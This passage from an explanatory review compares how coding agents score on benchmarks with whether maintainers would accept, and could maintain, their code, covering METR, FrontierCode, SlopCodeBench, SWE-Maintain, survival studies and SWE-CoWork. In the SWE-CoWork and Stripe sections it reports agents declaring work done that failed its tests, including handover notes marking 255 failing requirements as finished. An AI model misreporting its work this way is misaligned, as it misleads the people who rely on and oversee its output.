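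The earlier study's result of zero out of 15 is hard to compare with the later study's, though it looks worse. The reviewers in 2025 were not maintainers of the projects, they knew that an AI had written the patches, and they had no human patches as a baseline. They also insisted on tests and documentation, which matter more in mature projects with hundreds of contributors than elsewhere. Only four patches passed the tests, and even if half of all such patches were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16. The earlier study does give an idea of the work that remains on larger tasks. Every patch had at least three of the five kinds of fault that METR looked for, and although each fault was easy to correct, someone had to find them all.

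### One attempt and no feedback

The agents had a single attempt in both studies, whereas the 47 human patches in the later study were the versions that projects finally merged. METR was therefore comparing agents' first drafts with human work that had, in most cases, already been reviewed.

METR thinks it likely that "better prompting and agent elicitation could resolve many of the remaining problems", and it does not claim that a limit on the models' capability keeps them from passing review. It concludes that people who read a benchmark score as the share of real problems an agent can solve will overestimate how useful the agent is, unless someone gives the agent better instructions or feedback.

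The reviewers also worked without the automatic checks that most projects run on every pull request. These checks normally flag formatting faults before anyone reviews the patch, and an agent could use the results to fix them. The reviewers judged the human patches under the same conditions, but many of those patches had presumably passed such checks before the projects first merged them. If the checks had been running, the reviewers might have rejected fewer of the agents' patches for code quality.

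As with the kernS patch, how much a second attempt would prove depends on what help the reviewer would have to give. Judging an agent on a single attempt is too harsh when an automatic checker could point out the faults, but it is fair when the agent wrongly believes it has fixed a bug.

The objection also doesn't explain why maintainers so often rejected work that passed the tests, since both results came from the same single attempt. Having only one attempt is a good reason to doubt that the acceptance rate shows the most an agent can do, but it's no reason to trust the higher test pass rate.

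### Whether the gap is growing

METR also compared how fast models were improving by the maintainers' standard and by the tests. In the main analysis, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The table gives this gap for different parts of the data, with the standard error, a measure of chance variation, in brackets. A gap smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

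| Analysis | Average gap, in points | Yearly growth of the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

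The average gap is large in every row, but it is less clear that the gap is growing. Leaving out GPT-5, which was not the leading model when it was released, cuts the estimated growth by more than half and makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, the gap seems to have shrunk. All the estimates use at most five models, and METR itself calls the evidence weak.

Even if the gap did grow in percentage points, the patches would not necessarily be getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass the tests. If a model's test score rises from 40% to 80%, its acceptance rate rises from 20% to 40%, and the gap doubles from 20 points to 40, although a passing patch is as likely to be accepted as before.

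### Benchmarks that grade for acceptance

Paying maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive. FrontierCode, which the company Cognition released in June 2026, instead has maintainers write down their standards in advance. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours on a task. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would make them refuse a patch, and lesser points such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a score based on the weights of the criteria it meets.

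Some of FrontierCode's checks go beyond what an ordinary benchmark can test. It runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there don't detect the bug. Other checks limit which files a patch may touch or how many lines it may add. Agents also receive the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. This answers part of the complaint about missing context, since an agent that breaks one of those rules had been given it, but agents still get no comments from a reviewer.

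Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark launched, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that also gives zero to any run that looked up the solution online. By October the leading models scored over 50% on that version, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder one. The new version has tasks that need larger changes and have 43% more blockers, and it puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. When a user reports a bug in one part of the program, for example, a thorough agent also fixes the same bug in a neighbouring part.

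The harder version also separated models that had looked similar. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, widening the gap between them from about 10 points to about 28.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* compares passing tests with doing acceptable work more directly, because it reports both for the same runs. It has 100 tasks from 12 projects, with short instructions that read like a message from a colleague. The "basic" rate is the share of runs that pass all the tests of the program's behavior. To count toward the "tasteful" rate, a run must also satisfy criteria specific to the task, avoid needless code, follow the project's practice and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution. Two language models judge the last two requirements. Snorkel checked their verdicts against those of human reviewers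 and set a lenient threshold, so any score above two out of five passes.

The table combines the results for six models that appear on both benchmarks.

| Model | Senior SWE-Bench, tests only | Senior SWE-Bench, tests and quality | FrontierCode 2.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 26.3% |
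| Grok 4.7 | 49.5% | 27.4% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 44.0% | 22.7% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.4% | 20.2% | 17.7% |

The gap that METR found in the models of 2024 and 2025 persists. About 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs that passed the tests failed on quality, as did about half of Gemini 4 Argon's. There are signs of improvement since the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, which passed the tests in 46.8% of its runs but met the full standard in 18.1%, so more than 60% of its passing runs fell short. But progress has been uneven. The share of passing runs that fell short was 31% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44% for Claude Opus 5.

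The two benchmarks rank the six models in almost the same order, which is mildly reassuring because different companies built the benchmarks in different ways. This doesn't prove that they measure code quality, since the tests-only column gives nearly the same order. A generally stronger model may do better at everything.

The quality scores also depend a good deal on where the benchmark's designers set the standard. In July, Ehrenberg (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on tests alone (56.8% to 46.5%) but lower once quality counted (15.9% to 29.1%). On Snorkel's later leaderboard, GPT-5.5's tasteful rate is 29.5%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Claude Fable 5 still leads on quality, but it is now slightly ahead on tests too, so the two measures no longer rank the models differently.

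A FrontierCode score of 45.5% also doesn't mean that a maintainer would merge 45.5% of the patches. Acceptable patches lose points for lesser faults, so the share that clears every blocker must be at least as high as the score and is probably higher. The standard may also be stricter than the one maintainers usually apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, often because Cognition's checks had found subtle faults in the original. Cognition's published ranking includes only models, with no human baseline like METR's, so nobody can tell how many competent contributors would meet the same standard on their first attempt.

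Maintainers' experience provides a rough check on these numbers. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, Miguel de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests now sent to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. De Icaza writes that over the past year AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". This is one maintainer's view of one project, and contributors may have selected and corrected the patches before sending them, whereas nobody did this for the agents in METR's studies.

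## Whether agents' code can be maintained

A maintainer who rejects working code because of its quality predicts that the code will make later changes slower or riskier. Programmers call this burden technical debt, a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. Hasty code, like a loan, gets a feature out sooner, and everyone who changes the code afterwards pays interest as extra work.

Researchers have looked for this debt in agents' work in three ways. Some measure properties of the code, such as how much of it is duplicated. Some have an agent build on the code and count how often the next change succeeds. Others follow merged code in real projects to see how long it lasts and why people change it. Agents' code compares badly with human code when researchers measure its properties, but the difference shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when they measure what happens to the code afterward.

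### Properties of the code

Cyclomatic complexity, one of the oldest measures, dates from 1976 and counts the independent routes through a function. A function that runs straight from top to bottom scores 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. Someone changing a function that scores 12 has about a dozen routes to think about.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tracks measures of this kind while an agent extends its own program. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches that match the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote its first version around Python alone will have a lot to rewrite. The instructions describe only what the program must do, so the agent has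 to decide how to organise the code. At each checkpoint it receives the new instructions and its own files, but not its earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

Orlanski and colleagues call one form of decline "erosion", by which they mean that complexity collects in functions that are already complex. They first give each function a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(number of lines)

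Erosion is then the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a small search program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the settings | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Print the results | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Search the files | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |

Only the search function's complexity is above 10, so erosion is 96/128, or 75%. Now suppose the next feature needs four more "ifs" and 17 more lines. If the agent puts them all into the search function, its complexity rises to 16 and its length to 81 lines. Its mass becomes 16 × 9 = 144, and erosion rises to 144/176, or 82%. If the agent instead puts 16 of the lines into a new function and uses the last one to call it, the program does the same thing, but erosion falls to 65%.

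The cut-off at 10 makes the measure crude. Splitting the search function into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7 would reduce erosion to zero, whether or not the split made sense.

The benchmark's other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. The copied kernS function would count as duplication.

### How programs decline as agents extend them

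Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, none of them among the leaders of autumn 2026. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no model passed every checkpoint of any problem. The scoring is strict because a program must pass every test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones, so one early mistake can make it fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the checkpoints without the tests from earlier checkpoints, and 66.8% with only the core tests, which check what the instructions explicitly mention. Its programs usually did the main thing the instructions asked for but mishandled less obvious cases.

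Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The model had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options, and it never moved them into a shared function.

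The code in human projects also deteriorates, but more slowly. Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each. Erosion averaged 34% and verbosity 19% in these projects, compared with 68% and 44% in the agents' programs. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. It grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' programs as per sampled commit in the human ones.

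The human figures come from existing projects, though, not from people solving the same 36 problems. A program written from scratch in a few hours might have one oversized function whether a person or an agent writes it. The growth rates are also hard to compare, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature while a commit may be a one-line fix. But erosion was about as low in hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub (33%) as in the most popular projects (37%), so the low human figures aren't due to famous projects being more polished.

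Part of the difference comes from the prompt. The standard prompt contained little more than an instruction to solve the problem. When Orlanski and colleagues added a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 32% to 21%, close to the human average. Asking for a written plan first helped less. With either prompt, the code started out better but generally kept getting worse at about the same rate. The only exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the checkpoints when it had the list of bad habits.

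The better prompts also raised the cost of each checkpoint by 12% on average, and fewer checkpoints passed. GPT-5.5's score fell from 14.8% to 9.2% when it was given the list of bad habits. This fits poorly with the idea that erosion makes code harder to extend, because halving erosion should then have made the later checkpoints easier. The extra rules may have distracted the agent and hidden a benefit, but SlopCodeBench alone can't show that eroded code causes problems later.

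### Whether the next change succeeds

Several benchmarks give agents a series of related tasks and carry the code forward from one to the next. SWE-CI uses the pass rate late in a series to gauge how well early decisions have held up. SWE-Chain uses successive upgrades of software packages, and ChainSWE uses bugs that depend on one another. SWE-Milestone, first published as EvoClaw, covers 98 milestones, and Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates on it fall from 80% to 38%.

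Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* that a pass rate may fall because the later tasks are harder or because the code the agent inherited is worse. To separate these causes, researchers can give an agent the same task twice, once on top of human code and once on top of agent code. Two such experiments in 2026 reached different conclusions.

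The first, in June, was CodeThread, the method behind *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* It takes an ordinary benchmark task and empties the functions the task involves, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent rewrites each function from a detailed description of what it should do. The experiment keeps the agent's version only if it passes all the tests that the original code passed and still lacks the fix or feature the benchmark asks for. The same agent then attempts the benchmark task twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human one.

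The four models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two Chinese models, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Each attempted tasks from four benchmarks, which makes 16 comparisons. The agents did worse on agent code in 12 of them, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

Some of these figures are based on too few tasks to mean much on their own. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on a benchmark of new features, for example, comes from two tasks out of 16. The combined results are stronger evidence. In 454 cases, an agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other, and in 64% of those it succeeded on the human code. Chance alone would almost never produce such an uneven split. Across all the models, there are about 2,500 pairs, in which the agents succeeded roughly 53% of the time on human code and 48% of the time on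 agent code. Building on agent code therefore typically lowered the success rate by about 5 points, much less than the largest drop.

The second experiment, SWE-Maintain, followed in October. Pan and colleagues took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, an agent worked once from the developers' code and once from its own earlier code. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. The agents' completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because at the first change, where both starting points were identical, the two sets of runs differed by only 1.8 points, and in the opposite direction.

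The two experiments agree so far, but SWE-Maintain also carried the agents' failures forward, which CodeThread did not. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's starting code already failed tests from an earlier step. In over a quarter of those cases, the agent had produced no valid change in the previous step. These failures stayed in the code, and only 1.9% of the runs that inherited one ended with every test passing. They also lowered success on the new task by 7.6 points.

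One such failure occurred in unidiff, a library that reads patches. The agent had to add a function that reads a patch from text. It split the text into lines and lost the line-ending characters, so the hidden tests failed. Its next task was to let another part of the library accept text, and the agent found its own faulty method in the code and reused it. It succeeded at this second task when it started from the developers' version, which treats the text like an open file.

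Pan and colleagues then looked only at the pairs in which the agent's starting code passed all the earlier tests. They removed a few tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved or that they couldn't check, which left 619 pairs. In these pairs, the agents no longer did worse when they started from their own code. They finished with every test passing 57.0% of the time from their own code and 54.3% from the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind consists mainly of broken behaviour that nobody repairs, and much less of code that is hard to work with.

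### Why the two experiments disagree

CodeThread counts only agent code that passes the earlier tests, yet it still finds a disadvantage of about 5 points. SWE-Maintain applies a similar condition and finds no disadvantage. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
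| Projects | 78 projects in 10 languages | 50 Python projects, half of them under about 1,750 lines |
| Human version of the later change | 3.3 files on average | Usually one or two files |
| Pairs in which earlier tests passed | About 2,500 | 647 |
| Cost of agent code in those pairs | About 5 points | None detected |

Chance may account for part of the disagreement. SWE-Maintain reports a 2.7-point advantage for agent code, with a 95% range from a 0.5-point disadvantage to a 6.1-point advantage. If only the new task has to succeed, the estimate becomes a 1.1-point disadvantage, with a range from a 3.8-point disadvantage to a 1.6-point advantage. CodeThread gives no margins of error for its success rates, but treating its pairs as independent puts its 5-point disadvantage between about 3.5 and 6.7 points. That range just overlaps SWE-Maintain's range for the new task alone, so the results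 are closer than the labels "disadvantage" and "no disadvantage" suggest.

The type of task also seems to matter. The CodeThread models together lost about 3 points on SWE-bench Verified, whose small Python repairs are the closest match to SWE-Maintain's tasks, and SWE-Maintain can't rule out a loss of that size. The models lost more than 6 points on SWE-bench Pro, where the human solutions change five files on average. The average loss was about 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring. SWE-Maintain left out pure refactoring, and about half of its developers' patches changed 17 lines or fewer.

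CodeThread also makes the earlier code harder to avoid, because the next task is about functions that the agent has already rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks were unrelated to the earlier changes in their sequence, and only 122 involved a file that the developers had already changed. Awkward code can do little harm if the agent never has to work with it. The size of the projects may have had a similar effect, since an agent can read most of a 1,700-line program before changing anything. Neither experiment varied project size while keeping the tasks the same, so this is a guess.

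The loss also varied by model. Across CodeThread's four benchmarks, GPT-5 lost only about 1 point on agent code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost about 5, and GLM 4.7 lost almost 9. If the newer models in SWE-Maintain are more like GPT-5 than GLM 4.7, a loss near zero is unsurprising. Since each model worked on its own code, a large loss could mean either that the model writes code that is hard to extend or that it is bad at extending such code.

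The type of task and the choice of model are the best-supported explanations for why the experiments differ, because both visibly affect CodeThread's own results. If these explanations hold, the experiments are compatible, and building on agent code that passes its tests lowers scores little or not at all for small fixes with recent models but may lower them by several points for larger changes.

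SWE-Maintain includes a case of technical debt that the tests missed. The agent had to make parse_crontab, a project that reads timetables for scheduled jobs, work with Python 3. The developers defined replacements for the missing features once, for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. But code that the developers added later relied on their replacements, and at the third step the agent's version crashed in places unrelated to its task. The comparison favours the developers, since the later code was written to fit their version, but the agent had still corrected individual places instead of solving the problem once.

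Pan and colleagues advise teams to rerun the tests from earlier tasks after every change an agent makes, and the evidence for this is strong. Their further claim, that this protects later maintenance without reviews of agents' code for style or structure, goes too far. Their experiment used three-step sequences in mostly small projects, and agents made all the later changes.

### What complexity scores can predict

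In both experiments, ordinary measures of code mostly did not predict these problems. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* compared the agent and human versions of each function on cyclomatic complexity, nesting, length and number of operations. None of these differences helped predict which version would lead to failure.

A better clue was whether the agent had changed how a function handles bad input or errors. For example, the human version might stop with an error message when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with a default. When a language model found such a difference, the odds that the failure came on the agent's code rather than the human code were 1.8 times as high. These changes explain only some of the disadvantage of building on agents' code, because the language model could trace just 21% of the failures it examined to any difference between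 the two versions.

Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size, their complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on them. None predicted when an agent's earlier work would get in the way of the next task. The agent's own version helped more often when its code was simpler, but it helped in only 53 cases, and Pan and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

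These results weaken the case for treating erosion and verbosity as measures of maintainability. SlopCodeBench shows that agents write the kind of code that textbooks warn against. That such code makes the next change fail is a further inference, and researchers who tested it with similar measures found little support for it.

The measures may still matter over longer periods. CodeThread covers two steps and SWE-Maintain three, and two versions of the same few functions may not differ much in complexity. The 240-line main function in SlopCodeBench grew to that length over eight checkpoints. The average cost of a checkpoint also more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, though possibly just because the programs had grown. In all these experiments, the next developer was an agent. A person may need an afternoon to understand a 240-line function that an agent can read in moments,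 and none of the experiments measured how long a person would take.

### How long merged code lasts

Studies of real projects avoid some of these problems because they include human maintainers and months of ordinary work. They use three main measures:

- Survival is how long a line stays unchanged after the merge.
- Churn is the amount of later change to the same code.
- A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one.

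Many of these studies draw on AIDev, a collection of more than 930,000 pull requests from five coding agents.

*Will It Survive?* (2026) compared 648,959 lines that people and agents had added to 215 projects, and found that the agents' code did not change sooner than human code in the same projects. Industry reports had suggested that people soon rewrite or remove code written with AI. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed 182 projects for a year and also found similar survival overall, but the agents' lines needed corrections at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. If this gap holds up, it is a real difference in quality, though over 95% of the lines in both groups had needed no bug fix.

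Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, measured how often merged pull requests were reverted within 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to tell apart. On this measure, the agents differed more from one another than from people as a group.

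These rates are approximate. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file each pull request changed most, so some of the reverts counted may have undone a different change to that file. Many of Codex's pull requests also came from projects not in the human sample, and people may have given different agents different kinds of work.

Kraishan's measure of churn can make large pull requests look easier to maintain, because it divides the number of later commits to the most-changed file by the size of the pull request. Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. If the most-changed file in each of these typical pull requests later received three commits, churn would be about 0.6 for Claude Code and 5.8 for people.

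### How the counting changes the verdict

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reanalysed the lines of code from their earlier study, *Will It Survive?*, in 88 ways. They varied nine choices that researchers have to make in such studies, including how to track a line through later versions and whether to compare code within a project or across projects.

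They report hazard ratios, which compare how likely agent and human lines are to change at any given moment. If 10 in 10,000 untouched human lines change on a certain day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 8 in 10,000 untouched agent lines change that day, and a ratio of 1.5 means that 15 do.

Code from the four agents that usually work under closer human supervision (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, showed no clear difference in 19, and changed sooner in one. Copilot accounted for most of this advantage.

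The table shows some of the estimates from comparisons across projects. A range that includes 1 is compatible with no difference. Devin's result is consistent with a difference in either direction.

| What the analysis counts | Devin's hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Every line equally | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| Every line equally, without one very large pull request | 1.42 | 0.87–2.34 |
| Every line equally, only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | 1.00–2.90 |
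| Every pull request equally | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Every block of added lines equally | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |

The very large pull request contains 36,537 lines, or 42% of all the lines Devin added, and hardly any of them changed later. Counting every line equally therefore mostly shows what happened to that one pull request, while counting every pull request equally gives each of the hundreds of others the same weight. Both methods are reasonable, but the first measures what happens to the average line and the second measures what happens to the average pull request.

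The margin of error matters just as much. Treating each line of code as independent makes it much too small, because lines in the same project often change together, for example when someone reformats a whole file. Under that assumption, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for lines changing together, only three did, no more than randomly shuffled labels would produce. Comparisons within projects found no difference, but only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so those comparisons could have missed a difference smaller than threefold.

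Other measurement choices can create differences that have little to do with who wrote the code. Projects often store program-generated files and replace them wholesale. When these files were included, the share of lines attributed to humans that later changed rose from 25.0% to 46.5%, mostly because of one huge file. Tracking lines by their position in a file, a common method, was also unreliable. Rahman and colleagues checked by hand a sample of the changes this method reported and found that only 36% had happened. Most of the rest were moved lines or renamed files.

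The higher rate of bug fixes that Xia and Miller found is also sensitive to how bug fixes are identified. There are usually too many later commits to read, so researchers sort them automatically. Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data. With keyword rules, they found that the agents' code seemed to need corrections at a 32% lower rate than human code, but with language models the rate was 37% higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's labels agreed closely with a human check of 100 commits, so their finding may still be right for the projects they followed.

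Even a perfect count of surviving lines would be an ambiguous measure of quality. A line may stay the same for years because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because nobody dares to touch it. People also change good code to add features. All of these studies cover only code that maintainers merged, and reviewers may have corrected much of it first, so the studies provide little evidence about unreviewed agent code. The AIDev pull requests also date from before August 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then.

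People made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agents' code, and they made most of them however Rahman and colleagues counted. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain tested how well agents build on that code, but it is still unknown whether people take longer to build on it, or how much longer.

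## Whole assignments and everyday use

Most of the tasks discussed so far came with a written description of the change. At work, engineers often have to ask other people what they need, build something much larger than a bug fix, and then tell their colleagues which parts are finished. Several benchmarks from 2026 test more of this work, and agents complete few of the assignments. But in everyday use an agent rarely works alone, and a person who answers its questions and corrects its mistakes may still finish sooner than they would without it.

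### A new employee in a simulated company

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models as new employees of a simulated software company. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real software project, and covers 11 programming languages. The agent starts with a brief handover text and has to find the rest of the requirements itself. Some are in the company's records, and others are known only to some of the agent's 26 colleagues, who each have particular responsibilities and limited knowledge.

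The assignments are far larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where the human fixes change about 17 lines on average. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines in 60 files on average. The handover text is just over 200 words long, and six colleagues typically have the missing requirements. The agent can also look through a project board, documents, old chats and earlier code submissions, some of which conflict. It has eight hours to ask its questions, resolve the contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handover note.

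An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, typically sent its colleagues no messages and obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

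### Where the work broke down

Xuan tracked individual requirements through Claude Opus 5.5's runs. When the model first asked about an item on the project board, it went to the colleague responsible for that item 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was poor follow-up. Cornelißen reports that in 153 of the 450 cases in which a colleague asked the agent to wait, it never came back to the question.

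The agent also failed to carry out many of the requirements it had obtained. Of the failed tests that could be matched to a requirement, 56% were for requirements the agent had already obtained. In 49 runs it stopped while part of the assignment was still open. Its handover notes listed 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests.

Stripe, a payments company, saw how such a false report can arise when it ran its own small benchmark earlier in the year. The agents had to upgrade the Stripe software in a program without changing what the program did. In a passage reproduced on the website Ftrain, Stripe describes agents that checked their work by looking up a customer who didn't exist. The program returned an error, which the agents took as proof that everything worked. A more successful agent tested with realistic data it had created first.

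Missing information explains only part of the failure on SWE-CoWork. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start, each passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra reached nearly 79%. But neither model completed any more assignments. The higher pass rates fit the finding in *RealSWE* that agents do better when a request states the desired behaviour and the reason for it.

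A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an assignment has ten requirements with one test each. The agent isn't told about two of them and gets another two wrong, so it passes 60% of the tests. Given the full list, it may get the two missing requirements right and pass 80%, but the assignment is still incomplete because the other two are still wrong.

The findings on where the work broke down cover only Claude Opus 5.5 and rely on another model, GPT-6 Astra, to classify its behaviour. Xuan treats the links between behaviour and results as exploratory. A third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues. Real colleagues might mention something the agent had forgotten to ask about, or they might answer late and vaguely, so a real company could be easier or harder to work in. The experiment with full requirements depends much less on the colleagues, and it is the best evidence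 that better answers from them would not have been enough.

### How much of the gap comes from scoring

Some of the difference between a test score of 63% and a completion rate of 8% is arithmetic, because a worker who gets most things right will still rarely get everything right. If an assignment has five checks and each passes independently 78.1% of the time, all five pass in 0.781⁵, or about 29%, of runs. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

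| Chance of passing each check | All of 5 checks | All of 10 checks | All of 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 78.1% | 29% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The figure of 78.1% comes from Stripe Evals, a larger benchmark that Stripe published in November 2026 to test agents on connecting software to its payment system. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) gives this figure as the average score and reports that 29.4% of runs passed every required check. If each run had five independent checks, each with a 78.1% chance of passing, about 29% of runs would pass all five. The same results could therefore be reported as 78.1% in a press release or as 29.4% by a critic.

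Real checks are seldom independent, though, since one bug can make several fail at once. The failures then fall in fewer runs, so more runs are perfect than the table predicts. In the extreme case, every run passes either everything or nothing, and an average of 78.1% means that 78.1% of the runs are perfect. But if nearly every run fails exactly one check out of five, the average is almost the same and no runs are perfect. A buyer therefore can't work out from the average alone how often an agent finishes the job. If a perfect run on Stripe Evals scores 100%, the two figures together imply that the runs that failed something averaged about 69%, so most of them were probably well short of the goal but not worthless.

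By the same arithmetic, GPT-6 Astra's 63% test score and 8 completed assignments on SWE-CoWork are what one would expect from between five and six independent checks per assignment. If the checks were independent, raising the test score to 79% should have raised the number of completed assignments to about 28, but it stayed at 8. Strict scoring can explain why the completion rate is so low, but not why it failed to rise. Almost every unfinished assignment must have contained something that GPT-6 Astra got wrong even with a full description. Some of these obstacles may be faulty tests that reject good solutions, as many did in the original SWE-bench, and more information would not help an agent pass those.

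Strict scoring would also be hard on people. An engineer who meets each requirement 95% of the time would meet all 20 requirements of an assignment on the first attempt only about a third of the time. Most engineers would then get a few complaints and fix the problems, so a completion rate without a human baseline can make an agent look further from ordinary practice than it is.

### When partial work has value

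All-or-nothing scoring is the right standard when a partly correct result is harmful or useless. One task in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) is to repair a company's billing system, which has been issuing invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside service to find the rate for the buyer's address, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt whatever the business does. If the outside service rejects an address, the system must report the problem and still send the invoice. An agent that gets all of this right except the exemptions might pass 80% or 90% of the tests, but the company would overcharge its exempt customers.

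Partial work is worth more when the parts are useful separately. If a team asks for export to four file formats and gets three that work, its users can start with those three. Partial work also helps when a person intends to finish the job, provided that the person can see what is missing. The handover notes in SWE-CoWork didn't show this reliably. Of the 826 requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as done, 571 passed their tests, but the notes didn't show which ones, so a colleague would have to check all 826. If the agent had listed the other 255 as unfinished, the same code would have been much easier to use.

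A scoring rule can allow for both cases, as FrontierCode's does by separating blockers from lesser faults. Such a rule matches how people treat work better than a plain average or completion rate does, but it takes a lot of expert time for every task.

### Private code and office work

Agents might do worse on SWE-CoWork because its company is artificial. Real-SWE avoids this problem by using private code that Specific Labs licensed from real companies. Because the code is private, the models are also unlikely to have seen the solutions. The instructions are short, but everything the tests require is stated there or can be found in the code and the connected tools. Each model ran in the harness from its own maker or a similar company, as it would in an office.

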